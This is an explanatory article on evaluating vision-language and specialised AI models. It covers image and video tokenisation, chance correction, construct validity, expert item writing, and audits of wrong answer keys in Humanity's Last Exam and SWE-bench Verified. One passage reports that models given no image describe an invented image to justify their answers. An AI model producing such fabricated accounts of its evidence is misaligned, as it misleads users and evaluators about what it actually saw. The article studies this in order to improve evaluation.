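# Evaluating large language models on multimodal and specialised tasks: methods and pitfalls

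## What an evaluation of a multimodal or specialised model consists of

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly computing which word is likely to follow the words so far. A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images, and often video frames, as input. "Multimodal" is a broader term for any model or task that combines text with images, video or sound. An evaluation measures how well such a model does a certain kind of work, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each question or task, together with its image or other material, is called an item.

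Images make evaluation harder because a model can often reach the right answer without using the picture. Specialised work in medicine, law, science or software is hard to evaluate because few people can write a good question or tell whether the official answer is correct.

### How an image or a video reaches the model

Language models work on tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word, and represent each token as a long list of numbers. An image must be converted to the same form before a model can process it alongside text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book, divides the system that does this into a visual encoder, a language model and a connection between them. In the most common design, the encoder cuts the image into small squares, or patches, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It then adjusts each list using the others, so that the numbers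 for a patch of shadow also reflect what surrounds it. The connection converts these lists into visual tokens, which have the same format as the language model's text tokens and join the words of the question in a single sequence.

The number of tokens an image becomes depends on the model's maker. Anthropic's *Vision* guide to its Claude models sets one token for each block of 28 × 28 pixels, so a picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels takes 37 × 37 = 1,369 tokens. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* divides the same picture into a grid of 32 × 32 patches and, for one of its models, multiplies the resulting 1,024 by 1.2 to get 1,229 tokens. Each Claude model also has a size limit, and the service shrinks larger images before the model gets them, which can make small print illegible.

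Models receive a video as a series of still frames. According to Google's *Video understanding* guide, its Gemini models by default take one frame per second, use 66 or 258 tokens per frame depending on the resolution setting, and can lose detail in fast action. The open models in *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) take two frames per second, each labelled with its time, up to a cap, which was 384 frames in the paper's tests. If a video would exceed the cap, they spread the frames evenly across it, so an hour of video gets about one frame every nine seconds. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that "no encoder can recover an event from an unsampled frame". Some newer Gemini models also offer a mode in which the model selects which parts of the video to load, so the input depends on the question.

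### Why a model can answer with the image missing

A multimodal language model computes p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v), the probability of each text token tᵢ given the text tokens before it and the visual tokens v. Without v, it can still compute a probability from the text alone. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gives reasons why the result is often a confident answer. The language part has already been trained heavily on text, so it starts with a good guess. The training data contain no cases where the image is absent or belongs to another question, so training never penalises the model for answering without the right image. People also tend to ask about things that are visible, so the question itself is a clue to what the image shows.

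Across the ten domains in that study, at least one of five models answered 46% of the questions correctly without the image. A single model would score lower, since a question counted if any of the five got it right. The variation between domains is more informative, with the image adding between 1 and 77 percentage points of accuracy. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of questions that depend heavily on the image. Six open models answered 40–69% of its basic questions correctly with the image and only 5–9% without it.

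A model's explanation of its answer is a poor guide to whether it used the image. In *MIRAGE* (2026), models given no image often described one that would justify their answer, and these descriptions did not differ noticeably from those written with a real image present. Rerunning the items without the image is a much better check.

### From guessable photographs to expert exams

Kafle and Kanan (2016), in *Visual Question Answering*, date the first set of questions about images to 2014. A later survey, *Visual Question Answering using Deep Learning* (2019), identifies it as DAQUAR, which has 1,449 images and 12,468 question-answer pairs built on nine templates. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, then collected 614,163 free-form questions about 204,721 photographs, and told the question writers to ask only what required the image. Even so, a program that read only the question scored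 50%, against 58% for the best program that also had the photograph. People who could not see the photograph scored 41%, less than the question-only program, which had learned patterns in the question set. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that answering "yes" scored 87% on questions beginning "Do you see a", and that "tennis" was right for 41% of those beginning "What sport is". For each question, they therefore looked for a second, similar photograph with a different answer. *Yin and Yang* (2015) had already done this with clip-art scenes and yes/no questions, where guessing from the wording alone did no better than chance. On Goyal and Khot's paired photographs, the strongest existing program fell from 60% to 54%. The question-only program fell from 48% to 41%, a score that shows many questions could still be guessed without the image.

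By 2023 models were scoring well on everyday photographs, and benchmark builders turned to university material. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) contains about 11,500 items from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, and its images include charts, medical scans, sheet music and chemical structures. OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 56% at launch, while final-year students answering in their own subjects, with textbooks allowed, scored between 76% and 89%. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) likens the benchmark to a qualifying exam. As in earlier benchmarks, some questions could be answered without the image. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cartoon with a question asking which group most strongly supported the Grange, an American farmers' organisation. A text-only model picked "Western farmers" from general knowledge. The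 revised benchmark drops items that text-only models could reliably answer. A Chinese benchmark modelled on MMMU appeared in 2024, and a Korean one, *KMMMU*, in 2026.

### One item from start to finish

The following item is an invention, and so are all the results attached to it.

| Part | Illustrative example |
|---|---|
| Image | A chest X-ray taken from the front, 2,000 × 1,500 pixels |
| Question | A tall, thin man of 22 has sudden chest pain and is short of breath. What does the X-ray show? |
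| Options | (A) air around the right lung; (B) air around the left lung; (C) fluid around the right lung; (D) nothing abnormal |
| Answer key | B |

The answer key is the set of answers, tests or reference solutions used to mark responses. Here a radiologist might have written it, perhaps after checking a later CT scan. Keys contain errors, so a model can lose points for a correct answer. When Singla and colleagues had a language model write questions and answers from images alone, human reviewers corrected 231 of the 540 answers.

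The next component is the harness, the software and settings that present items to a model and collect its answers. It loads the X-ray, joins the question to the options, adds an instruction such as "Reply with one letter", and sends everything to the model. It also limits the length of the reply and sets how much randomness goes into it. All of these choices can affect the score. On Claude models older than version 4.7, for example, this X-ray would shrink to 1,269 × 952 pixels, which could obscure the thin line at the edge of the lung that indicates a small collapse. Clark and colleagues warn that developers sometimes don't publish their prompts or the number of video frames they used, which makes scores from different sources hard to compare.

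Suppose the model responds, "The edge of the left lung has come away from the chest wall. B." The harness finds the letter, compares it with the answer key and scores the response 1. If the model had written "collapsed left lung" and no letter, a crude marking rule would have scored it 0, even though a radiologist would accept the answer.

Some benchmarks give partial marks. Agrawal and colleagues asked ten people each question, then gave a model's answer full marks if at least three of them had given it and partial marks if only one or two had. The marks are then averaged across all items. If a model gets 148 of 200 items right, its accuracy, the share of items answered correctly, is 74%.

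### What guessing earns

An accuracy of 74% is hard to interpret without the chance level, the average score from random guessing. If every item has four options, the chance level is 25%, or about 50 of the 200 items. If the number of options varies, the chance level is the average probability of guessing each item correctly. For 150 items with four options and 50 with two, that is (150 × 0.25 + 50 × 0.5) / 200, or 31%. Open questions, where the model must produce the answer itself, count as almost zero in this average. A second baseline is to always choose the most frequent option, which scores 25.8% on the MMMU test set, compared with 23.9% for random choice.

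Chance-corrected accuracy subtracts the accuracy expected from guessing and rescales the result so that a perfect score is still 100%. The formula is (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), which turns the illustrative 74% into 65%. The correction can change how we interpret a result. When Yue, Zheng and colleagues raised the number of options in MMMU-Pro from four to as many as ten, random choice fell from 24.9% to 12.8% and OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 64.7% to 54.0%. After correction, the two GPT-4o scores are 53% and 47%, so nearly half of the 10.7-point drop came from the lower chance of guessing correctly.

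The chance level is the expected score of a guesser who ignores the question, which is too low a baseline for items like the X-ray one. A tall, thin young man with sudden chest pain is the textbook patient for air around a lung, so a model with no image can rule out C and D and guess between A and B. That strategy scores 50% on such items, and 74% is a much weaker result compared with 50% than with the chance level.

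### Training, validation and test data

A model learns from its training data. Developers use validation data to choose between versions, prompts and settings, and keep test data for the final score. Goyal and colleagues divided their paired benchmark into roughly 443,000 question-image pairs for training, 214,000 for validation and 453,000 for testing. MMMU has no comparable training set. It has 150 items that serve as worked examples in prompts, 900 for choosing settings and 10,500 for testing. Data that a developer tunes against no longer provides a fair test, so Agrawal and colleagues kept part of their test data in reserve and did not publish scores on it. A large gap between a program's ordinary score and its score on the reserve would prompt an investigation. The reserve resembles what evaluators now call a held-out set, which is kept from the public and from model developers until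 the test is run.

Contamination occurs when a model gets information about the answers other than by using the ability being tested. *MIRAGE* reports that mentioning a benchmark's name raised accuracy when the model had no image, and attributes this to patterns learned from public training items and to leaked test items.

A model has overfitted to a benchmark when training or selection aimed at that benchmark raises its score, but the gain does not carry over to new tasks of the same kind. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a video model on 10,000 items built like those in a test of spatial understanding. Its score rose by 20 points when it was tested with the video and by 19 points when it was tested without it, so there is little reason to expect the model to judge real rooms better.

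A shortcut is a cue that lets a model answer correctly without using the ability the item is meant to test. In an example from Brown and colleagues, a model asked for the height of a refrigerator in a photograph can recall that most refrigerators are between 150 and 180 cm tall and answer without measuring anything.

### Ability, behaviour, usefulness and safety

Even a clean score measures only ability under test conditions. The illustrative 74%, for example, comes from sharp images with four options, one of them right. It doesn't measure how the model usually behaves. In ordinary use, a doctor might photograph a screen with a phone, offer no options, or forget to attach the picture, and the model might ask for the image or invent a finding. The score also doesn't measure usefulness, which depends on whether a radiologist misses less, or works faster, with the model than without it. A model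 can be accurate mainly on the cases the radiologist would have got right anyway.

Benchmark scores and people's preferences can differ. Clark and colleagues tested 21 models on a set of video benchmarks and separately asked people to choose between pairs of answers, mostly to open-ended questions. GPT-5 had the second-highest benchmark average, 70.6, but came tenth in the preference ranking. The smaller GPT-5 mini averaged 65.0 and came fourth. The two exercises used different questions, and the answer people prefer may not be the one that helps them most. Still, someone choosing between these two models by benchmark average would have picked the one people liked less. Yue, Ni and colleagues consider a strong score on MMMU necessary but not sufficient for expert-level AI, partly because exams cover only some of what experts do. The extent to which a benchmark measures what it is meant to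 measure is called construct validity.

Safety depends on which errors a model makes and how much harm they cause. An average score counts a missed collapsed lung and a mislabelled old rib fracture as one lost point each, though the first can kill a patient within hours. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude can analyse general medical images but is not designed to interpret complex scans such as CT or MRI. A high score on a radiology benchmark would not be enough to justify disregarding that warning.

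## Deciding what the score should mean

A score supports a claim about a model only if four steps are sound. Researchers define the ability or behaviour of interest, which they call the phenomenon, choose tasks to represent it, set a rule for scoring the responses, and make a claim from the result. Construct validity depends on all four steps, so a flaw in one can spoil an otherwise careful benchmark.

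### How each link can break

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, as an example. The phenomenon to be measured is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are the word problems, and a response counts as correct if its final answer exactly matches the answer key.

The definition fails if it covers several abilities or relies on a term with no agreed meaning. The GSM8K paper attributes the difficulty of its problems to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so a low score could come from a weakness in either. Two evaluators can test quite different things under a contested term such as "harmlessness".

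Tasks can fail to represent the phenomenon they are meant to measure even when every item is sound. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on AIME and still fail on problems with larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

A scoring rule can also measure a skill that the benchmark isn't meant to test. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a structured format such as JSON, a strict notation for data. A model that makes the right diagnosis but misplaces a bracket may get no marks. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the formatting skill separately or allowing retries.

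Finally, evaluators can claim more than their results support. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman give the example of evaluators who measure accuracy on mathematics problems and report "mathematical reasoning". Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but see a problem when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning.

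### Writing the objective down first

The easiest safeguard is to write down what the score should mean before choosing a benchmark. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide on this, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its main audience as technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, evaluators following the draft would first record how they will use the result and what ability they are assessing, then record whether each benchmark measures that ability directly or is only a proxy.

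The evidence an evaluator needs depends on whether the score is a direct measure or a proxy. For a direct measure, *Best Practice* (2026), which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on the NIST draft, advises checking how much of the relevant work the items cover and whether their format resembles real use. For a proxy, such as a licensing exam standing in for hospital work, evaluators need evidence from experts and actual use that the two are related.

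The intended use also affects which score matters. An employer that wants to avoid missing strong candidates needs a different measure from one that wants to screen out weak ones. If a failure could be catastrophic, the average may be the wrong measure, and the NIST draft allows for assessing worst-case behaviour.

The Network also warns that automatic marking leads evaluators to test whatever a machine can score. In radiology, that means setting multiple-choice questions when the job is to write reports. The Network's guidance doesn't cover building new benchmarks or assessing expert professional work, so anyone testing a model for a profession will need more than this guidance.

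### What 445 benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark papers establish these links. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, which a keyword search narrowed to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened the titles and abstracts and left 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those papers, kept 445, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

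| What the paper does | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Samples items at random, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Reuses items from existing benchmarks, at least in part | 42.6% |
| Scores by exact matching, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

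Of the definitions, 47.8% were of contested terms. In 12.3% of the papers, all the items came from convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data are easy to get.

The review ends with eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon, and measure its parts separately.
2. Keep unrelated skills from affecting the score.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of tasks.
4. Explain the limits of any reused data.
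5. Check for contamination and keep a held-out set.
6. Compare models with statistical methods.
7. Study the errors models make.
8. Justify the benchmark's construct validity.

Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every point, but they ask developers to publish the checklist and explain what they skipped.

These percentages describe what researchers wrote in their papers, not how often the benchmarks are wrong. A paper can define its phenomenon perfectly and still have a faulty answer key, and a paper with no statistical test may report a gap too large to be due to chance. To find the actual errors, someone would have to inspect the items, check the answer keys and rerun the models. Bean and colleagues write on their group's website that "most benchmarks don't measure what matters", but a review of papers can't establish that.

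Some of the percentages are also unreliable. Two experts independently read 46 of the papers and agreed on whether the phenomenon was defined only 54% of the time, little better than chance. The sampling methods they listed overlapped by 38% on average. The review also reports that 31.2% of papers compare their results with a more realistic setting, but only 23 papers did so. The percentage seems to count benchmarks that the experts judged realistic in themselves. The review excluded benchmarks that need audio or video, and may have missed those in specialist journals. The review is good evidence that weak reporting is common, but much weaker evidence about any particular medical or video benchmark.

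### Sampling the work of a profession

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model can help with chest X-rays. The evaluator should begin by listing the department's tasks from a full year of its log, so that winter infections don't dominate. Staff can add tasks the log will miss, such as comparing a scan with an older one, asking for a better image or phoning the ward about an urgent finding. If the test covers only naming what is in the image, the evaluator should say so.

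The next step is to weight each kind of case by how often it occurs and how much harm an error does. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that ordinary accuracy leaves out the harm. One simple remedy is to multiply frequency by harm. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Main finding | Cases per 1,000 | Cost of an error | Frequency × cost | Model's accuracy |
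|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 700 | 1 | 700 | 95% |
| Infection or fluid | 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 85% |
| Misplaced tube | 70 | 10 | 700 | 70% |
| Collapsed lung | 30 | 20 | 600 | 60% |

The model gets 90% of all cases right, which is its accuracy when each kind of case is weighted by frequency alone. Its accuracy is 79% when each kind is also weighted by the harm an error would do, and this figure is closer to what a patient would care about. The evaluator should publish both figures, along with the accuracy for each kind of case.

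The number of items collected of each kind needn't depend on the weights. A random sample of 300 scans would contain about nine collapsed lungs, so a single mistake would change the accuracy on that finding by about 11 percentage points. It is better to collect perhaps 75 cases of each kind and apply the weights when computing the score.

Inputs need the same treatment. Some scans come from portable machines at the bedside and are blurred or tilted. Others come with an earlier scan, or their referral note is missing or wrong. If a fifth of the department's scans come from portable machines, a test that uses clean textbook images will probably overstate how well the model will perform there. A few test items should also have the wrong image or no image, if that happens in practice.

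The experts who draw up the list and set the penalties should be currently practising, and should come from more than one hospital because practice varies between hospitals. They should set the penalties separately, before anyone runs the model. If one radiologist rates a missed collapsed lung at 10 and another at 40, the illustrative score ranges from 81% to 76%. That range may be acceptable. But if the disagreement changed which model ranked first, the hospital would have to settle it before choosing a model.

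### Exams, records and cases written for the test

Exam questions are the easiest items to get. They come with official answers and often with human candidates' scores, which can serve as a baseline. But examiners write for people, and can take for granted skills that every candidate has and a model may lack, such as telling left from right in an image. They also have little reason to ask the same question in several wordings, although rewording can change a model's answer. Published exams are also likely to be in the training data. An exam is most useful as a quick first screen, since a model that fails it is unlikely to be worth a test that takes more effort.

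Records of real work have a realistic mix of cases and are as messy as real data, but they show what someone did, which may not have been correct. Relying on confirmed diagnoses skews the mix of cases, because patients who had a follow-up scan tend to be those whose doctors were already worried. Privacy law may also prevent the hospital from sharing the test items, so outsiders can't check them.

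Practitioners can write cases to fill the gaps, including rare emergencies that a year of records might contain only once. New cases are also less likely to have leaked. But people remember striking cases and tend to leave out the irrelevant detail that makes real ones hard. Expert time is also expensive, and a second expert still has to check the answers.

For a decision about use in a hospital, the test should usually be based mainly on records, because the other sources can't show what the work is normally like. Written cases can cover dangers that rarely appear in the records, but their results should be reported separately.

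### What thousands of models' scores can add

Besides judging the items, evaluators can check validity by comparing the scores of many models. If two benchmarks both measure skill in radiology, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Scores on the two should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a law benchmark. Otherwise, there is little reason to think the two benchmarks measure anything specific to radiology.

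Kearns (2026), who also worked on the review of 445 benchmarks, tests ways of doing this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of text-only, multiple-choice questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark.

Psychologists use latent factor models for this purpose. These assume that a few hidden abilities produce the scores:

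x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's scores, f is its hidden abilities, L is how strongly each score depends on each ability, and e is the error specific to each test. The method works reasonably well for people, but language models differ enormously in size, meaning the number of parameters (adjustable values) they contain. Larger models do better at almost everything, so the strongest pattern in the scores, which the method treats as a general ability, may simply reflect size. In Kearns's data, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tests had in common, and that factor rose with model size.

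Scaling laws, which computer scientists use to predict performance from size, have a different weakness. A recent version compresses the scores into a few combinations that capture as much of the variation as possible, and treats these as abilities. This amounts to setting e to zero. If one test's odd wording lowers certain models' scores, the method counts the effect as part of their ability, and the estimate may then not apply well to other tests.

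In Kearns's combined model, a language model's size influences its abilities, its abilities influence its scores, and each test has its own error term. Scores are also assumed to follow an S-shaped curve from the chance level up to 100%. Under this model, the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns concludes that the apparent general ability was a stand-in for size.

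The results only partly support this. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and its largest factors were 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve alone was enough to break up the dominant factor. Adding size improved two standard measures that balance fit against complexity, though the fit itself was slightly worse.

Kearns then left out each of the 19 sets of questions in turn and predicted the best models' scores on it from the other 18. The average squared error, on a transformed scale, was 1.16 for the combined model, 1.47 for the scaling-law method and 3.56 for size alone. The combined model is a sensible idea, but this test doesn't convincingly show that it predicts better than the scaling-law method. Although it won on 12 of the 19 sets, its advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of the gap between their average errors came from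 a single set.

Researchers also can't tell from statistics what a factor is. Kearns derived the factors from the data and interpreted them afterwards, but suggests that later work start from a theory. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) goes further and argues that a benchmark needs a place in a theory of how capabilities relate, which researchers can then test against the scores.

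A hospital comparing three models has far too few models for any of these methods. It can still use published scores to check whether a radiology benchmark ranks models differently from a general one, preferably among models of similar size. In Kearns's data, the average correlation between sets of questions fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after controlling for model size.

### Turning "good at radiology" into a testable claim

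"Good at radiology" covers dozens of tasks and several kinds of scan, and leaves "good" undefined. The replacement below is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

| Link | Decision |
|---|---|
| Phenomenon | Detecting air around a lung on a frontal chest X-ray |
| Tasks | 1,000 scans of adults from the emergency departments of two hospitals in 2026: 200 with the condition and 800 without, each with its referral note |
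| Scoring rule | Three radiologists set the answer key, using later CT scans where they exist; the evaluator reports missed cases and false alarms separately |
| Claim | On scans like these, the model finds at least 90% of cases and raises a false alarm on no more than 8% of the rest |

Suppose the model finds 190 of the 200 cases, or 95%, and raises 40 false alarms on the other 800 scans, or 5%. It meets both targets. The result would still not license any of these statements:

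- **Most of its alarms are right.** The test contains far more collapsed lungs than a normal day's work. At 30 cases per 1,000 scans, the model would raise about 77 alarms, of which only 28 or 29 would be correct.
- **It can read chest X-rays.** Nobody tested it on tumours, fractures or misplaced tubes, or asked it to write a report.
- **It will work elsewhere.** Children, other hospitals and other machines were not in the sample.
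- **It sees the collapsed lung.** Some of the referral notes may have given the answer away, so the evaluator would have to rerun the test without the images.
- **It is as good as a radiologist.** That needs radiologists reading the same scans under the same conditions, without the later CT.
- **It can work alone.** The Princeton University researchers note that 90% accuracy may be enough for a system that assists a person and too low for one that acts by itself.
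- **Patients will benefit.** That depends on what doctors do with the alarms. In a trial of medical advice to the public, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) found that models' clinical knowledge did not carry over to the people using them.

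## Writing and checking questions in a specialised field

After deciding what a score should mean, evaluators need items with correct official answers. In a specialised field, experts need to write each item and check one another's answers.

### From source material to release

Suppose a team is writing questions about emergency chest X-rays. It starts from material that can establish the correct answer, such as a later CT scan or a surgeon's notes, and records the source and its date with each question. Without that record, nobody can recheck the answer key later. In law, the date also matters because the right answer may change when a statute does.

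A practising radiologist then writes the question, the answer and a short explanation of why the answer is right. The model never gets the explanation, but checkers need it because they cannot tell from the answer "B" alone that the radiologist mixed up left and right.

Next, a second radiologist solves the item without seeing the answer or the explanation. This is stricter than reviewing, because a reviewer who knows the answer tends to interpret the question in a way that fits it. If each expert independently gets 10% of items wrong, and picks at random among three wrong options when they do, both will choose the same wrong answer on only about 0.3% of items. The real figure will be higher, because people who learned from the same textbooks make some of the same mistakes. In software, where the answer key is a set of tests, a second programmer should write a solution from the task description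 alone and run the tests on it.

Where the two experts differ, a third adjudicates, seeing both answers and the reasons for them but not who gave which. If they differ on 70 of the 400 items, the outcome might look like this:

| What the adjudicator finds | Items | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| The second expert slipped | 25 | Keeps the item |
| The key was wrong | 20 | Corrects the key |
| The question allows both answers | 18 | Rewrites it and asks someone new to solve it |
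| The evidence can't settle it | 7 | Leaves it out of the main score |

The team then runs a pilot with a few models and a few radiologists, mainly to find faults such as images that fail to load, two options that mean the same thing, or items on which several strong models agree with each other but not with the answer key. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a repaired version of a well-known benchmark, used extreme results of this kind as a reason to send an item back to experts, but didn't treat agreement among models as proof that an answer was right.

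When the team releases the benchmark, it holds some items back, numbers the version and gives users a way to report errors. If it later corrects items, it must rerun the older models so that their scores are comparable with new ones. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants coding leaderboards to also publish audit results, unstated requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

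### Why filtering for hard items collects wrong keys

Some builders also use a trial run to select items, keeping only those that current models get wrong so that the benchmark stays difficult for longer. But the results don't distinguish a hard question from one with a wrong answer key. A model that correctly answers a wrongly keyed item is marked wrong, so the item stays in.

Suppose a share e of the submitted items have wrong keys, and models fail a share f of the sound ones. If every wrongly keyed item gets through, the share of wrong keys among the survivors is

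e / (e + (1 − e)f)

Suppose a filter keeps only the questions that models fail. Of 1,000 submitted questions, 50 have wrong answer keys, and the models fail 20% of the other 950. The filter keeps all 50 questions with wrong keys and 190 of the sound ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 21%. If stronger models fail only 5% of the sound questions, the error rate rises to 51%. In practice, the filter will remove a few questions with wrong keys, because a model makes the same mistake as the question's author.

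It makes sense to filter questions before the most careful expert review, because checking the 240 that remain takes less work than checking all 1,000 submissions. But the reviewers then have to expect faults in about one in five of the remaining questions, and they need enough time to find them.

### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects, about 14% of them with an image. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote them, attracted partly by a prize fund of $500,000. The organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, describe the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Contributors tried each question on several leading models. All the models had to fail a question with a short exact answer, and all but one had to fail a multiple-choice question. Of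 more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 passed this filter, and human reviewers reduced these to 6,000 candidates before the organisers made the final selection. If questions with wrong answer keys always passed the filter, an error rate of 3% among the attempts would have become 16% among the 13,000.

The human review was poorly suited to removing those errors. Reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but they mainly checked whether a question followed the guidelines. According to the preprint of the same work, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reviewers didn't have to fully verify a question writer's explanation if that would take more than five minutes.

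In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. One of its agents and independent experts checked the official answers against published research. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the literature supported about half of the answers and that about a fifth depended on interpretation. FutureHouse found that the literature directly contradicted 29% (± 3.7 percentage points). According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

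The organisers commissioned their own review of a subset of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and estimated that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Much of the difference between this figure and FutureHouse's comes from how errors were counted. The organisers had several reviewers look at each question and let its author reply. When they instead counted every question to which at least one reviewer objected, their figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. In several cases, one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer.

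The organisers give two further reasons why outside reviewers might overcount errors. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the listed options, while the reviewers looked for literature that supported the answer on its own. Other questions draw on the contributors' own experiments, which published work may not cover.

Using several reviewers is sensible, since a lone objector is sometimes wrong. The point about unpublished experiments is a weaker defence. If no outside expert can confirm an answer, users of the benchmark can't tell a model's mistake from the author's. Such an item shouldn't count towards the main score, even if its answer happens to be right. 18% is still nearly one answer in five. The organisers estimate 15.4% for the whole public set, after audits in which students from leading US universities solved samples of 200 questions. A sample of that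 size has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way.

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions in two stages. In the first, outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation separately, and several models attempted each question repeatedly. Internal experts then passed an item only if they had positive evidence that its question and answer were sound, and 668 items passed unchanged. In the second stage, two expert teams independently proposed repairs that kept each item's purpose, and models suggested more. Internal experts chose or combined these proposals with as few edits as possible, producing 1,143 repaired items. The other 689 remain in the release, marked as uncertain, with notes on what is in doubt and what expertise could resolve it.

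One repaired question concerned the location of the damage in a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most of the eye muscles. The key was changed from the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem, to the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus. The 1,832 items outside the first group did not all have wrong keys, however. Some needed a repair only to the explanation, which has no effect on scores, and the rule for passing was deliberately strict.

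The repairs raised leading models' accuracy on the text-only questions by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on items whose question or answer had changed. These gains imply that the repairs changed the question or answer in about a quarter of the text-only items. The ranking of the seven models in the results table barely changed, but some gaps did. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 to 4.9 points.

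After the repairs, GPT-5.2 also did better on the changed items (52% correct) than on the whole set (43%). One possible reason is that many of these items had passed the difficulty filter only because they were faulty. But models had also helped to propose the repairs, so some of the new keys may just be the answers that models tend to give. The experts had the final say, which reduces this risk. New experts could measure the remaining risk by solving a sample of the repaired items without seeing the old or new key.

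Models' stated confidence can also help evaluators find faulty items. It rose by about 2 to 11 points on items whose faulty wording was corrected, so evaluators with little expert time could start by checking the items on which models are unusually unsure.

### What wrong keys do to scores

Suppose, for illustration, that 18% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, and that a model matches these wrong answers only if it has memorised them. A model that has memorised none of them then scores 0.82 times its true accuracy.

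| Model | Score if all keys are right | Score if 18% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A: true accuracy 90% | 90% | 74% |
| B: true accuracy 80% | 80% | 66% |
| C: true accuracy 80%, with a random 30% of the key memorised | 86% | 76% |

When 18% of the answer key is wrong, the 10-point gap between models A and B narrows to about 8, and no model can score above 82% without memorising answers from the key. Model C overtakes A because it earns marks on wrongly keyed items, where A's correct answers are marked wrong. C needs to memorise only 24% of the answers to catch up with A, compared with half if the key were sound. In a multiple-choice test, a wrong answer will sometimes match a wrong key by luck, which narrows the gap between A and B slightly further.

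Wrong keys also account for many of a strong model's apparent errors. Model A is marked wrong on 26% of the items, and 18 of those 26 percentage points come from items with wrong keys. An auditor who examined only A's failures would find wrong keys in 69% of them, although the rate for the whole benchmark is 18%.

### Faulty tests in software benchmarks

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 used a sample of this kind. The benchmark's 500 tasks come from real issues, mostly bug reports, in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a change. The change counts as correct if it passes tests the model hasn't seen, some of which check the new behaviour while others check that nothing else broke. When OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to remove unfair ones.

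*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow because they required details of the solution that the description didn't specify. For example, one task from Pylint, a tool that checks code, involves showing type information in diagrams. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description doesn't mention, so a working solution without a function of that name fails.

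In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description hadn't asked for. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single problem with a function, but the tests cover three problems that the original programmer fixed together. The remaining 5.1% had other faults. Three reviewers had checked each task in 2024 without catching all of these faults. A programmer who wrote a solution to the Pylint task from its description and ran the tests would probably have hit the error straight away.

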